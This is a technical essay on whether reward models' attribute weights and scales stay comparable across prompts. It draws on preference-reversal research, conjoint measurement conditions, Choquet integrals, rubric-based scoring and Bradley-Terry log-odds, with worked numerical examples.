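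Later studies found the effect in other tasks. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people were more likely to favour the option that was better on the main attribute when choosing or judging strength of preference than when matching or pricing options. Ratings fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Gates learn their weights from people's choices, so they may give the main attribute more weight than those people would when matching options.

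Tversky and colleagues also tested whether an attribute gets more weight when its units match those of the answer. People predicted students' performance in one course from a grade in a second course and a class rank in a third. The weight of grades relative to ranks was 1.06 when people predicted a grade and 0.58 when they predicted a rank. For bets, the weight of the probability of winning relative to the payoff was 2.7 when people rated attractiveness and 0.75 when they named a price.

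Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, obtained similar results for grades and ranks with 258 people. They also gave 77 students the 1986 market value in dollars and the 1987 profit rank of twelve companies, and asked half to predict each company's 1987 market value in dollars and half to predict its rank. On average, the students predicting dollar values put Chevron above Dow Chemical, but those predicting ranks put Dow Chemical higher.

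| Relative weight | First task | Second task | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades to ranks, in Tversky and colleagues | 1.06, predicting a grade | 0.58, predicting a rank | 1.8 |
| Grades to ranks, in Slovic and colleagues | 1.04, predicting a grade | 0.67, predicting a rank | 1.6 |
| Earlier market value to profit rank | 1.78, predicting dollars | 0.47, predicting a rank | 3.8 |
| Probability to payoff | 2.7, rating a bet | 0.75, pricing a bet | 3.6 |

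As with a gate, the factors are easier to interpret than the relative weights. A relative weight of 1.06 depends on how the researchers scaled the two predictors, so it doesn't show that grades mattered slightly more than ranks. The scaling was the same in both tasks, so it cancels out of the factor.

Slovic and colleagues also asked 200 people to evaluate pairs of bets, one with a higher chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. People could match the bets by adjusting the chance or the prize until both were equally attractive. Someone who says that a 60% chance of winning $125 would be as attractive as a 33-in-36 chance of winning $50 must prefer the $50 bet to a 50% chance of $125. The bet with the higher chance was preferred in 76% of direct choices and 73% of matches on the chance, but in only about half of matches on the prize and 37% of pricing decisions.

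*Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* reports a similar bias in direct trade-offs, where an attribute gets more weight when it serves as the "currency". Asking how many extra words would offset one fewer error may therefore give a different exchange rate than asking how many fewer errors would offset the extra words. Anyone comparing exchange rates across prompts should use the same method on each, or an effect of the method could look like an effect of the prompt.

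### Why a close fit is weak evidence for common scales

In the 1988 article's regressions, the multiple correlations between people's answers and the best weighted sum of the predictors ranged from .96 to .99. This close fit suggests, but does not prove, that the scales are right and only the weights differ between tasks.

But a regression can fit this well with the wrong scale. Suppose a judge scores 25 profiles, with levels from 1 to 5 on each of two attributes. On prompt $p$, the judge adds the levels, and on prompt $q$, the judge adds their squares. Going from 1 to 2 is worth the same as going from 4 to 5 on $p$, but on $q$ these steps are worth 3 and 9, so the prompts do not share attribute scales. A regression on the original levels still gives a multiple correlation of 1 on $p$ and .98 on $q$.

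The 1988 figures are therefore compatible with both common scales and scales that differ considerably. Increasing functions of a few levels tend to correlate highly with each other, and a regression with preset scales doesn't test whether other scales would fit better. Averaging over people can also hide differences between them. Slovic and colleagues got multiple correlations of .99 from average predictions in their studies of grades and companies. In an analysis of bets that treated each person separately, the median was .95.

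They acknowledge that their weights come from averages and correlated predictors, and that people's predicted ranks may not be a linear function of their predicted grades. They therefore also compared the orders directly. In 21 pairs of students, one student had the better grade and the other the better rank. People who predicted grades favoured the student with the better grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for people who predicted ranks. This is good evidence that the task changes the order, but a change of scale, like a change of weights, could reverse preferences.

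Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, point out that the experiment on rating and pricing bets also confounded probability with payoff. Its results therefore could not distinguish a change in weights from a change in scales or in the rule that combines them. Distinguishing these requires varying the attributes independently.

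### Fixed scales and a changing rule

Mellers and colleagues propose that people use the same scales for probability and money in both tasks, but add them when rating a gamble's attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it. If $s$ is the subjective probability of winning and $u$ the utility of the prize, the attractiveness rating increases with $cs + u$, where $c$ is a constant, and the price increases with $su$.

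Both rules have an additive representation, since $\log(su) = \log s + \log u$. But the additive scales for prices are logarithms of those for ratings, whereas contingent weighting requires the two sets to be linearly related. The interlocking condition can therefore distinguish the two theories.

The researchers combined six probabilities with six prizes to make 36 bets. Four groups of about 40 students each either rated the bets or stated the most they would pay to play them, alongside many other bets that were mostly poor or mostly good. An additive representation fitted each group's average answers closely. When the researchers plotted the additive scales from prices against those from ratings, however, the points followed a curve resembling a logarithm, not a straight line. They also made a direct comparison of the orders, which amounts to a test of interlocking. In the groups that saw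 mostly poor bets, four of the averages were:

| Chance of winning | Prize in dollars | Average price in dollars | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 17.50 | 3.98 | 37.98 |
| 9% | 56.70 | 3.90 | 42.95 |
| 9% | 9.70 | 0.88 | 20.35 |
| 29% | 3.00 | 0.85 | 23.03 |

Compare two increases in the prize with the same step in the chance of winning, from 9% to 29%. In the pricing task, raising the prize from $17.50 to $56.70 is worth less than that step, and raising it from $3 to $9.70 is worth more. In the rating task, both comparisons are reversed. Which prize increase is larger therefore depends on the task, so the interlocking condition fails and no change of weights can explain the results.

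One set of utilities can explain the disagreement if the rule changes between adding and multiplying. The researchers estimated utilities of 1.54, 3.99, 5.81 and 11.67 for prizes of $3, $9.70, $17.50 and $56.70. Adding depends on differences, and the utilities of the two larger prizes differ by 5.86, compared with 2.45 for the two smaller ones. The smaller pair is farther apart in ratio, which matters for multiplying, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 2.0.

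These four bets alone would be weak evidence, because the price differences are only 8 and 3 cents. The researchers' estimates reverse one of these differences, with the product $su$ about 2.8 for the 9% chance of 56.70 dollars and 2.5 for the 29% chance of 17.50. The curve based on all 36 bets is more convincing, and the groups that saw mostly good bets showed a similar pattern.

A theory in which the scales themselves change from task to task could also account for the curve. Mellers and colleagues reply that its logarithmic shape would then be a coincidence, whereas their theory predicts it. They also tested the prediction that including bets with a prize of zero would push people towards multiplying, because adding would make a bet more attractive as the chance of winning nothing rose. In a group that rated bets with gains and losses but no zero prizes, the ratings looked additive for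 67% of people and multiplicative for 21%. In another group, which also saw zero and near-zero prizes, the figures were 37% and 63%, a shift that changing only the weights would not produce.

Birnbaum's requirement that the same scale values work in different tasks is called scale convergence. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) tested it in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* by having 48 students evaluate bets in four ways: attractiveness ratings, buying prices, selling prices and how strongly they preferred one bet to another. Ratings followed an additive rule, prices a multiplicative one, and strength of preference a more complicated one. The researchers fitted these rules twice, first with separate scales for each task and then with one set of scales for all four. They measured misfit as the percentage of variance left unexplained, summed over the tasks.

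| Bets | Separate scales | Common scales |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 7% | 9% |
| Losses | 12% | 18% |

Using common scales reduced accuracy only slightly for gains. For losses, it increased the misfit by half, though the researchers saw no systematic pattern in the errors. The test also doesn't show that only the rule changes between tasks. In the best-fitting model, buyers and sellers weighted the better outcome differently, and in judgments of strength of preference, an attribute's weight depended on how much the two bets differed on it.

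Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) later combined the two explanations in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*. They added choices and ratings of apartments to the evidence from bets and concluded that people change either their strategy or their weights from task to task, while their utilities stay the same. For apartments, the more important attribute affected choices more than ratings, in line with the prominence effect.

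Prompts could also change the rule for combining attributes. On a question about a drug dose, safety might multiply correctness, because a dangerous answer is worthless however accurate the rest of it is. On a question about film history, the two might add. The interlocking condition would then fail even though people's scales for safety and correctness had not changed, and the orders alone could not distinguish this from a change of scales. A gate could not reproduce the change of rule, because it can change the weights on its attribute scores but not how it combines them.

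*The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, another study of apartments, separates the effect of the task from that of the surrounding options. People chose between apartments or rated them, given the monthly rent and the distance to campus. Some saw a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, and others the reverse. Changing either the task or the range could reverse preferences between the same two apartments. Of the 25 apartments common to all conditions, the most expensive, which was also the closest, ranked anywhere from the 28th to the 80th percentile. The researchers argue that the task changed the weights, as in contingent weighting, whereas the range changed the scales themselves. The range could also affect a comparison between prompts if the available responses to $p$ varied mainly in correctness and those to $q$ mainly in length. Showing judges the same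 ranges of correctness and length on both prompts would avoid this.

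## When the common scales are lost too

When a gate changes only the weights, each attribute keeps one scale for all prompts. Reward models can depart from this pattern in at least five ways. In some, the common scale still exists but the test for it no longer works, while in others even the responses to a single prompt no longer have an additive order.

### The scale changes shape

Suppose that answers cite up to three sources and run to 500, 400 or 300 words. Prompt $p$ asks for help with a literature review, where each further source is as useful as the last. Prompt $q$ asks for a date that will settle a bet, where the first source does most of the work. An answer's reward is the sum of two of these values:

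| | No source | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 500 words | 400 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on $p$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value on $q$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both orders are additive. On $p$, the first source exactly makes up for going from 400 to 500 words, and so does the third. On $q$, the first source more than makes up for those 100 words, by 2 to 1. The interlocking condition then requires the third source to make up for them on $q$ too. It fails, because three sources in 500 words total 3.5, less than the 4 for two sources in 400 words, so no change of weights could explain the two orders.

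A gated reward model can behave like this even though its gate only changes weights, because its readouts process the prompt and response as one text. Most reward models do the same, according to *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026). The formula in *Mecellem Models* instead makes each attribute score a function of the response alone. If the readouts really used nothing else, a text would have the same scores under every prompt and this failure could not occur, but the model also couldn't detect whether the text answered the question.

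Additivity still holds within each prompt. Each prompt can have its own interval scale for sources, but the two prompts share only an ordinal scale, on which more sources are better. An experiment that only compared answers with no source to answers with one source would not reveal the problem, because an attribute with two levels has a single step and no other step to compare it with.

### A weight of zero

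If correctness has no weight on $q$, all its levels tie there, and the order on $q$ contains no information about the size of its steps. We can still construct its scale on prompts where correctness matters. But if brevity is the only other attribute, the order on $q$ doesn't determine an interval scale for brevity either. There is no other attribute to trade it against, so any increasing function of brevity represents the order. With more attributes, we can still use tradeoffs on $q$ to scale the ones that matter there, as long as there are at least two.

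The interlocking condition also no longer gives evidence about the scale. If we take the rulers from $p$ and check the result on $q$, the condition holds automatically, provided that brevity is desirable on both prompts. If we take the rulers from $q$, it fails, because every step in correctness is worth nothing on $q$ and the condition then requires all steps to be equal on $p$. The proof of the theorem divides by the weight on the prompt that supplies the rulers, so it doesn't apply when that weight is zero.

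A softmax gate never outputs exactly zero, but a tiny weight has much the same effect. With a weight of 0.001 on correctness and 0.999 on brevity, going from the worst correctness score to the best raises the reward by as much as about 0.001 points of brevity. That may be less than the difference made by a single word, and an experimenter could not divide it into smaller steps.

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a weaker form of independence called weak separability. One level of an attribute may be preferred to another in some circumstances and tie with it in others, but the preference may never reverse. If we treat the prompt as one of the circumstances, an attribute's weight may be zero for some prompts but may not change sign.

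### A weight that changes sign

A weight might also change sign between prompts, as ArmoRM's coefficient on verbosity could. Suppose four lengths have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the weight on length is 1 for prompt $p$ and −0.5 for prompt $q$. The weighted values for $q$ are then 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5. The steps are still equal, so the interval scale is preserved, but its order is reversed.

The interlocking condition fails nonetheless, because the theorem assumes that both prompts agree on which direction is better. For the attribute that changes sign, we can repair the condition by reversing both comparisons on $q$:

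$$\text{if } (a,t) \succsim_p (b,s),\quad (d,s) \succsim_p (c,t) \quad\text{and}\quad (a,v) \succsim_q (b,u), \quad\text{then } (c,v) \succsim_q (d,u).$$

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are levels of that attribute. The two comparisons on $p$ still imply that the step from $c$ to $d$ is at least as large as the step from $a$ to $b$. If the weight is negative, the larger gain becomes the larger loss.

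Negative weights do no harm if they are negative on every prompt, because penalizing a failure everywhere is equivalent to rewarding its absence everywhere. *ARES* (2026) presents a method that generates training questions together with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring the answers. Each rubric must contain positive weights for desirable properties and negative ones for failures. A weight changes sign only if the same criterion helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For example, a clarifying question may be welcome after a vague request but annoying after a precise one.

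An apparent change of sign can instead be a change of shape. If the best length is 800 words on $p$ and 200 on $q$, going from 300 to 500 words improves an answer to $p$ and worsens an answer to $q$. But going from 800 to 1,000 words worsens both, whereas with a reversed scale one would improve. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to test lengths on both sides of each optimum.

### A gate that also reads the response

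AdaJudge condenses a response into three vectors: the network's state at the last token, the average state over the response, and an average that gives more weight to tokens that a learned scorer rates highly. A small network turns each vector into a score. A router, which acts as the gate, takes all three vectors and the average state over the prompt's tokens as input and outputs three softmax weights. Because the router's input includes the response, two responses to the same prompt can get different weights, although Miao and colleagues call the router prompt-conditioned.

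The three scores are alternative estimates of overall quality, not named attributes, though Miao and colleagues plan to extend the design to criteria such as factuality and helpfulness. Mixing the scores helped a little in a test that used a 4-billion-parameter base model and varied only this final stage. AdaJudge scored 70.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5 for the best single vector, and 66.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 65.1. The test did not include a router that reads only the prompt, so these gains may not depend on reading the response.

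With named attributes, such a router can destroy additivity within one prompt. Suppose the weights on safety and helpfulness are 0.9 and 0.1 if safety is below 0.5, and 0.3 and 0.7 otherwise:

| Safety | Helpfulness | Weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.88 |

A developer might choose these weights so that safety dominates when an answer is unsafe. But the less safe of two answers ranks higher when both have helpfulness 0 and lower when both have helpfulness 1. This violates independence, so the order has no additive representation.

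A gentler gate can satisfy independence and still fail. Let the weight on safety be 0.7 when safety is 0.6, 0.6 when it is 0.8, and 0.5 when it is 1, with the rest on helpfulness. The rewards are:

| | Helpfulness 0 | Helpfulness 0.2 | Helpfulness 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Safety 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In this example, the reward always rises with safety and with helpfulness. Two pairs of responses tie, one at a reward of 0.48 and the other at 0.60. Under double cancellation, these ties imply that a response with safety 0.6 and helpfulness 0.3 ties with one that has safety 1 and helpfulness 0. Their rewards are 0.51 and 0.50, so double cancellation fails.

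Some developers build in such dependence on purpose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is unmet. The criterion keeps a fifth of its credit if a strong prerequisite certainly fails, and three fifths if a weak one does. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 72.6 on benchmarks of medical, writing and legal tasks, compared with 66.4 for one trained with a plain weighted sum. Cancelling the dependent credit entirely gave 64.0, so the benefit depends on how the criteria interact.

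The reward in *StructReward* (2026), for models that reason about images and text, does cancel credit outright. It contains the term

$$0.75 \times \text{correct answer} \times \text{matching steps} \times (1 + 0.15 \times \text{consistency}).$$

Steps that match a reference solution earn no reward if the final answer is wrong. The reward is additive only among correct answers with the same consistency score, where it is a weighted sum of matching steps and formatting.

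### Weights that follow the ranking of the attributes

The Choquet integral, which decision analysts use for criteria that interact, also lets the weights depend on the response, but in a more orderly way. The weights depend only on how the response's attribute values rank against one another. With the same two pairs of weights as before, and $s$ and $h$ for safety and helpfulness, it could be

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.9\,s + 0.1\,h & \text{if } s \le h,\\ 0.3\,s + 0.7\,h & \text{if } s \ge h. \end{cases}$$

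Each attribute now gets more weight when it is the weaker of the two. The formulas give the same reward where $s = h$, so the reward doesn't jump when the weights switch. With helpfulness at 0, safety scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give rewards of 0.12 and 0.18. With helpfulness at 1, they give 0.46 and 0.64. The safer response gets the higher reward in both cases, which removes the contradiction.

In general, the integral uses a number $\nu(A)$ for every set $A$ of attributes. This number is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the full set, and adding an attribute never lowers it. If we sort the attribute values from lowest to highest as $f_{(1)}, \dots, f_{(n)}$ and set $f_{(0)} = 0$, then

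$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{(i)} - f_{(i-1)}\big)\,\nu(A_i),$$

where $A_i$ contains the attributes whose values are at least $f_{(i)}$. The example has $\nu = 0.3$ for safety alone and 0.1 for helpfulness alone.

Timonin (2018), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, notes that the integral is an ordinary weighted sum among responses that rank the attributes in the same way. Additivity therefore holds within each such region but not across them. In the example, a point of safety is worth nine points of helpfulness in one region and three sevenths of a point in the other. Both regions span the full range of both attributes, so no single pair of functions fits both regions. There is one region for each of the $n!$ rankings of $n$ attributes, which would be about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ regions for ArmoRM's 19 attributes.

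The integral has to compare levels of different attributes, such as whether safety is lower than helpfulness. That comparison is meaningless in an additive representation, because each attribute's zero is arbitrary. Bouyssou and Pirlot raised this objection and called the treatment of unlike attributes an open question. Timonin answers it with axioms that locate the regions from the preference order, by finding where a cancellation condition holds.

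Another of the axioms requires steps on an attribute to keep the same order of size in every region. It closely resembles the interlocking condition, with regions in place of prompts. An attribute can therefore keep a common scale even when the weights vary among responses to one prompt, if they vary in a way that satisfies this axiom. A router that reads thousands of features may have no such regions, because its weights can differ for every response.

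### Weights that depend on the comparison

Every model so far gives each response to a prompt a single reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, points out that this holds whether or not the reward is additive. Cycles become possible if the weights depend on which two responses a judge compares.

Suppose response A scores 2 on correctness and 6 on clarity, B scores 3 and 4, and C scores 4 and 2. The judge treats a correctness gap of one point as negligible, so clarity gets most of the weight unless the gap is larger:

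| Comparison | Weights on correctness and clarity | Rewards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1, 0.9 | 5.6 and 3.9 | A |
| B and C | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.9 and 2.2 | B |
| A and C | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.4 and 3.8 | C |

Response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so giving each response a single fixed reward cannot reproduce these choices. Response A is worth 5.6 in one comparison and 2.4 in another. The scores come from Tversky's example of an employer who prefers the more intelligent applicant but ignores small differences in test results.

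Tversky also proved a theorem about judges who compare responses attribute by attribute. Such a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ when

$$\sum_i \varphi_i\big(r_i(y) - r_i(y')\big) > 0,$$

where each $\varphi_i$ is a continuous, increasing function that treats gains and losses symmetrically. The effective weight on a gap $d$ is $\varphi_i(d)/d$, which varies with the gap unless $\varphi_i$ is linear. With three or more attributes, the preferences are free of cycles only if every $\varphi_i$ is linear, and the rule is then a weighted sum with fixed weights. Any weights that vary with the gap in this way must produce a cycle somewhere. Independence survives, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, so each attribute's levels keep a consistent order even though whole responses do not.

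It is less clear that people have cyclic preferences. Tversky offered students bets in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Six of eight students chose the larger prize when the bets were neighbours but the better chance when they were far apart, which produced cycles. He had selected the eight from a group of 18 because their first choices suggested this pattern. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and data from more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of such preferences.

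Language models that judge pairs directly are more obvious candidates. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found non-transitive judgments in all four of its scenarios, each comparing outputs from three models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in theory, assuming that both the relevant qualities and their weights depend on the prompt and the two responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from real ratings by letting a different attribute, such as honesty or helpfulness, decide each pair. This shows that ordinary attribute ratings can produce cycles, but not that any rater has such preferences.

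Weights can also depend on a whole group of responses. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces a criterion's weight when the best responses in the current group already satisfy it. By default, it multiplies the weight by about 0.36 if the criterion is 40% satisfied and by about 0.01 if it is 90% satisfied, then rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. This makes sense in training, because a criterion that every response meets gives the model nothing to learn, and the method beat fixed weights on six benchmarks. But the ranking of two responses can reverse when the others in their group change, so exchange rates measured in one group need not hold in another.

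### Attributes that change with the prompt

A rubric written for one question may share no criteria with the rubric for the next. *Autorubric* (2026) describes the benchmark ResearcherBench, which has 65 research questions and 931 criteria, each written for a specific question. A response either meets a criterion or doesn't, and its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria for that question.

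Each question's scores are additive by construction, although *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that this kind of scoring only assumes that criteria contribute independently. The interlocking condition compares the same attribute levels on two prompts, but a criterion such as "names the paper that introduced the method" may have no counterpart on another question. The condition is then neither true nor false, so it can't be tested across questions. Even a shared criterion would have only two levels, so only its weight, not its scale, could change.

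*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates a rubric's weights from the prompt and the criteria and applies them to every response to that prompt, much as a gate does. It argues that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one and credit overlapping criteria more than once. Such weights are comparable only within a question, even if two questions use the same numbers. ResearcherBench, for example, gives core findings a weight of 3. If the weights average 2, one core finding makes up a quarter of the score on a question with six criteria, but about 7% on one with 21.

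The weights may not be accurate within a question either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The two agreed only modestly on average, and in 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with higher weights tended to get lower ratings from the panel.

A rubric partly shared across tasks preserves more. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 that apply only to some. When a criterion doesn't apply, its weight goes to the others in its category, so the category's total stays the same. In one category worth 7% of the score, two of the seven criteria are conditional. If all seven were equally important, each would count for 1% when all apply and 1.4% when only five do. The five would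 gain weight relative to criteria in other categories while their scales stayed the same, which is contingent weighting produced by a fixed formula rather than a gate.

Developers could also pool the criteria of each rubric into broad attributes, such as the share of factual criteria that a response meets. Every prompt would then have an attribute with the same levels, and the interlocking condition would apply again. But the levels would be well defined only if responses that met the same share of a rubric by meeting different criteria were equally good.

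## Interval meaning from ratings and choice probabilities

Intervals can come from sources other than trade-offs between attributes. The spacing of ArmoRM's attribute scores comes from ratings, and the spacing of its rewards comes from how often people choose one response over another. Neither source requires the comparisons used in conjoint measurement, but each requires its own assumption.

### Ratings as equal steps

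ArmoRM linearly maps ratings from different kinds of scale to a range from 0 to 1. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while safety labels are only true or false, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues convert to 1 and 0. In RLHFlow's published code, the five HelpSteer ratings correspond to scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the step from a rating of 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The developers chose this equal spacing, but the ratings themselves may be only ordinal.

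The argument for using ratings anyway is that choices discard information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same training label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Even if the ratings are only ordinal, the gap from 1 to 5 is larger because it contains the gap from 2 to 3. But it is four times as large only if the steps between adjacent ratings are equal.

Assuming that ratings have interval meaning can affect even the order of the attribute scores. A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average rating. Suppose all raters give response A a 3, while half give response B a 2 and half a 4, so both average 3. If the ratings are only ordinal, we can relabel the top rating from 4 to 5, and B then averages 3.5 and ranks above A. The quantiles in Dorka's QRM are more robust, because relabelling the ratings relabels every quantile in the same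 way and so keeps the order of two responses at any one quantile level. Once QRM averages the quantiles, relabelling can change the order.

The mapping also sets the units of the gate's weights. One step on HelpSteer is 0.2, one step on UltraFeedback is about 0.1, and the step from unsafe to safe is a full point. With equal weights, making an unsafe answer safe therefore counts for more than the 0.8 between the worst and best helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer. The safety score is also a different kind of quantity, because a readout fitted to zeros and ones by least squares estimates the share of raters who would call the answer safe. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 means that ten more raters in a hundred would call it safe, and with equal weights this counts as much as half a step of helpfulness on HelpSteer.

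If raters use the rating form in the same way on every prompt, a rating step has the same size on every prompt, and each attribute has a common scale without any test of interlocking. But raters may judge each answer by what the prompt allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated how much of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It was about 2% in HelpSteer2's training data, which has 10,160 prompts, and 24% in the older HelpSteer data. The low figure is consistent with raters grading relative to the prompt, but also with the answers being equally good on all prompts. Comparing the two datasets doesn't show which explanation is right, because they differ in their responses, raters and rating procedure.

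### Choice probabilities as log-odds

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a difference in reward is a log-odds, so choice frequencies determine its size. Suppose people choose A over B 75 times in 100, and B over C 99 times in 100. The log-odds are 1.1 and 4.6, so B's lead over C is 4.2 times as large as A's lead over B. Under Thurstone's rule, which assumes Gaussian noise, it is only 3.4 times as large. The ratio of the intervals therefore depends on the assumed form of the noise as well as on the frequencies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry rule as a special case of a more general model, under particular assumptions about the distribution of rewards.

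The two rules also make different predictions about A and C. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply, so people should choose A over C with odds of 3 × 99, or 297 to 1. Under Thurstone's rule, the odds are about 740 to 1. People's choices could show which rule fits better, but that would take thousands of judgments of a single pair, and preference data usually contain only one per pair. As Sun and colleagues note, a network must then estimate the log-odds by generalizing from other pairs. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, such a network recovers the true differences as the data grow. Its estimates are least precise for lopsided pairs, because an error that moves a predicted probability from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds by 0.70, while one that moves it from 50% to 51% changes them by only 0.04.

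Raters' mistakes can help measure how much better one option is than another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which examines which rewards would remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. In the relevant setting, an agent acts over many steps and a person compares whole runs. If the person always picks the better run, the choices reveal only an order, because a tiny lead and a huge one produce the same pick. If the person errs more often when the runs are close in value, in the way the Bradley-Terry rule describes, the error rate reveals how close they are. Noisy comparisons of this kind therefore determine the reward more fully than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues add that this result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds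 would not have the same effect.

The noise also sets the unit. In deriving the rule, Sun and colleagues assume that raters' deviations have the same spread on every prompt. If the spread is actually twice as large for poems as for tax advice, the same difference in quality produces half the log-odds on a poem. A reward difference of 1 would then mean the same level of agreement among raters on both prompts, but twice as large a difference in quality on the poem.

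A reward model can rank responses well and still get the probabilities wrong. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its predictions are right, so that, for example, 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where each task offers four responses. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and varied between the benchmark's categories. A high benchmark score is therefore not enough to justify reading a model's reward differences as log-odds.

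Ratings and choices agree well on order. Of the 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs on which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some of their models, the preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. This doesn't establish that they agree on intervals, which would require each extra step in the ratings to multiply the odds of being chosen by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in predicted choice probabilities, given the error in predicted scores. For example, if the mean squared error of the scores is 0.08, the average error in the probabilities is at most 10 percentage points. The proof assumes that the true scores already produce the choices through the Bradley-Terry rule, so it doesn't show that ratings are such scores.

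### A constant for every prompt

A preference pair normally compares two responses to the same prompt, so these comparisons leave a separate constant $c(p)$ in the reward undetermined for each prompt. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, people can also compare runs with different starting points, which play the role of prompts, and this leaves only one constant shared by all starting points.

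Ratings do fix the constants, because a regression loss penalizes a model that scores every response to a prompt too high. One might expect ArmoRM's rewards to inherit this, as its attribute scores come from ratings. But the gate interferes. Let $m_i$ be the average of corrected attribute $i$ over all prompts and responses. The reward then splits into two parts:

$$R(p,y) = \sum_i g_i(p)\,m_i + \sum_i g_i(p)\,\big(r'_i(p,y) - m_i\big).$$

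The first part depends only on the prompt. Suppose correctness averages 0.7 and safety 0.9. If one prompt gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first part is 0.74. If a second prompt gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.86. The change in weights adds 0.12 to every reward on the second prompt, regardless of the answers. That is more than the average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 that Nadaf measured between preferred and rejected responses. Training the gate doesn't correct this offset, because the gate's loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

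Measurements of ArmoRM fit this account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that on HelpSteer2's validation prompts, 81% of the variation in ArmoRM's combined reward lies between prompts, compared with 51% for its helpfulness score alone and almost none for the human ratings. Smaller differences within prompts would also raise the percentage, so these figures don't prove that constants that vary by prompt are the cause.

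The constants that training leaves free can still be meaningful. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. With the raw scores of six reward models, the selected responses had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, but selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had learned only from pairwise preferences, including the two with the largest drops. Their training objective could not have fixed the constants, but the networks had evidently learned something about which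 prompts tend to get good answers.

Supervising the constants helps further. The researchers trained versions of the same small model with and without a term that ties the average reward on each prompt to the average rating there. The version without the term ranked 76.1% of within-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version with it. But when each version was used to select 30% of a pool, the responses selected by the version with the term were rated 0.12 points higher. A third version, trained on average ratings from other prompts, did about as badly as the version without the term.

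The comparisons across prompts that Sun and colleagues recommend would also fix the constants. In simulations with 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts were better at picking the best of 500 responses than models trained on the same number of comparisons within prompts. However, the annotators in these simulations were existing reward models, which always give some ranking across prompts, whether or not it means anything.

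### What weights that sum to 1 predict

ArmoRM's weights sum to 1 on every prompt, and one factor $\beta$ converts all reward differences into log-odds. Together, these two features make a prediction that doesn't depend on the gate's output. If one response scores higher than another by the same amount $\Delta$ on every corrected attribute, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta \sum_i g_i(p)\,\Delta = \beta\Delta.$$

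At the start of training, $\beta = 100$. A response that leads by 0.02 on every attribute then has log-odds of 2, so people should choose it 88% of the time, whatever the prompt.

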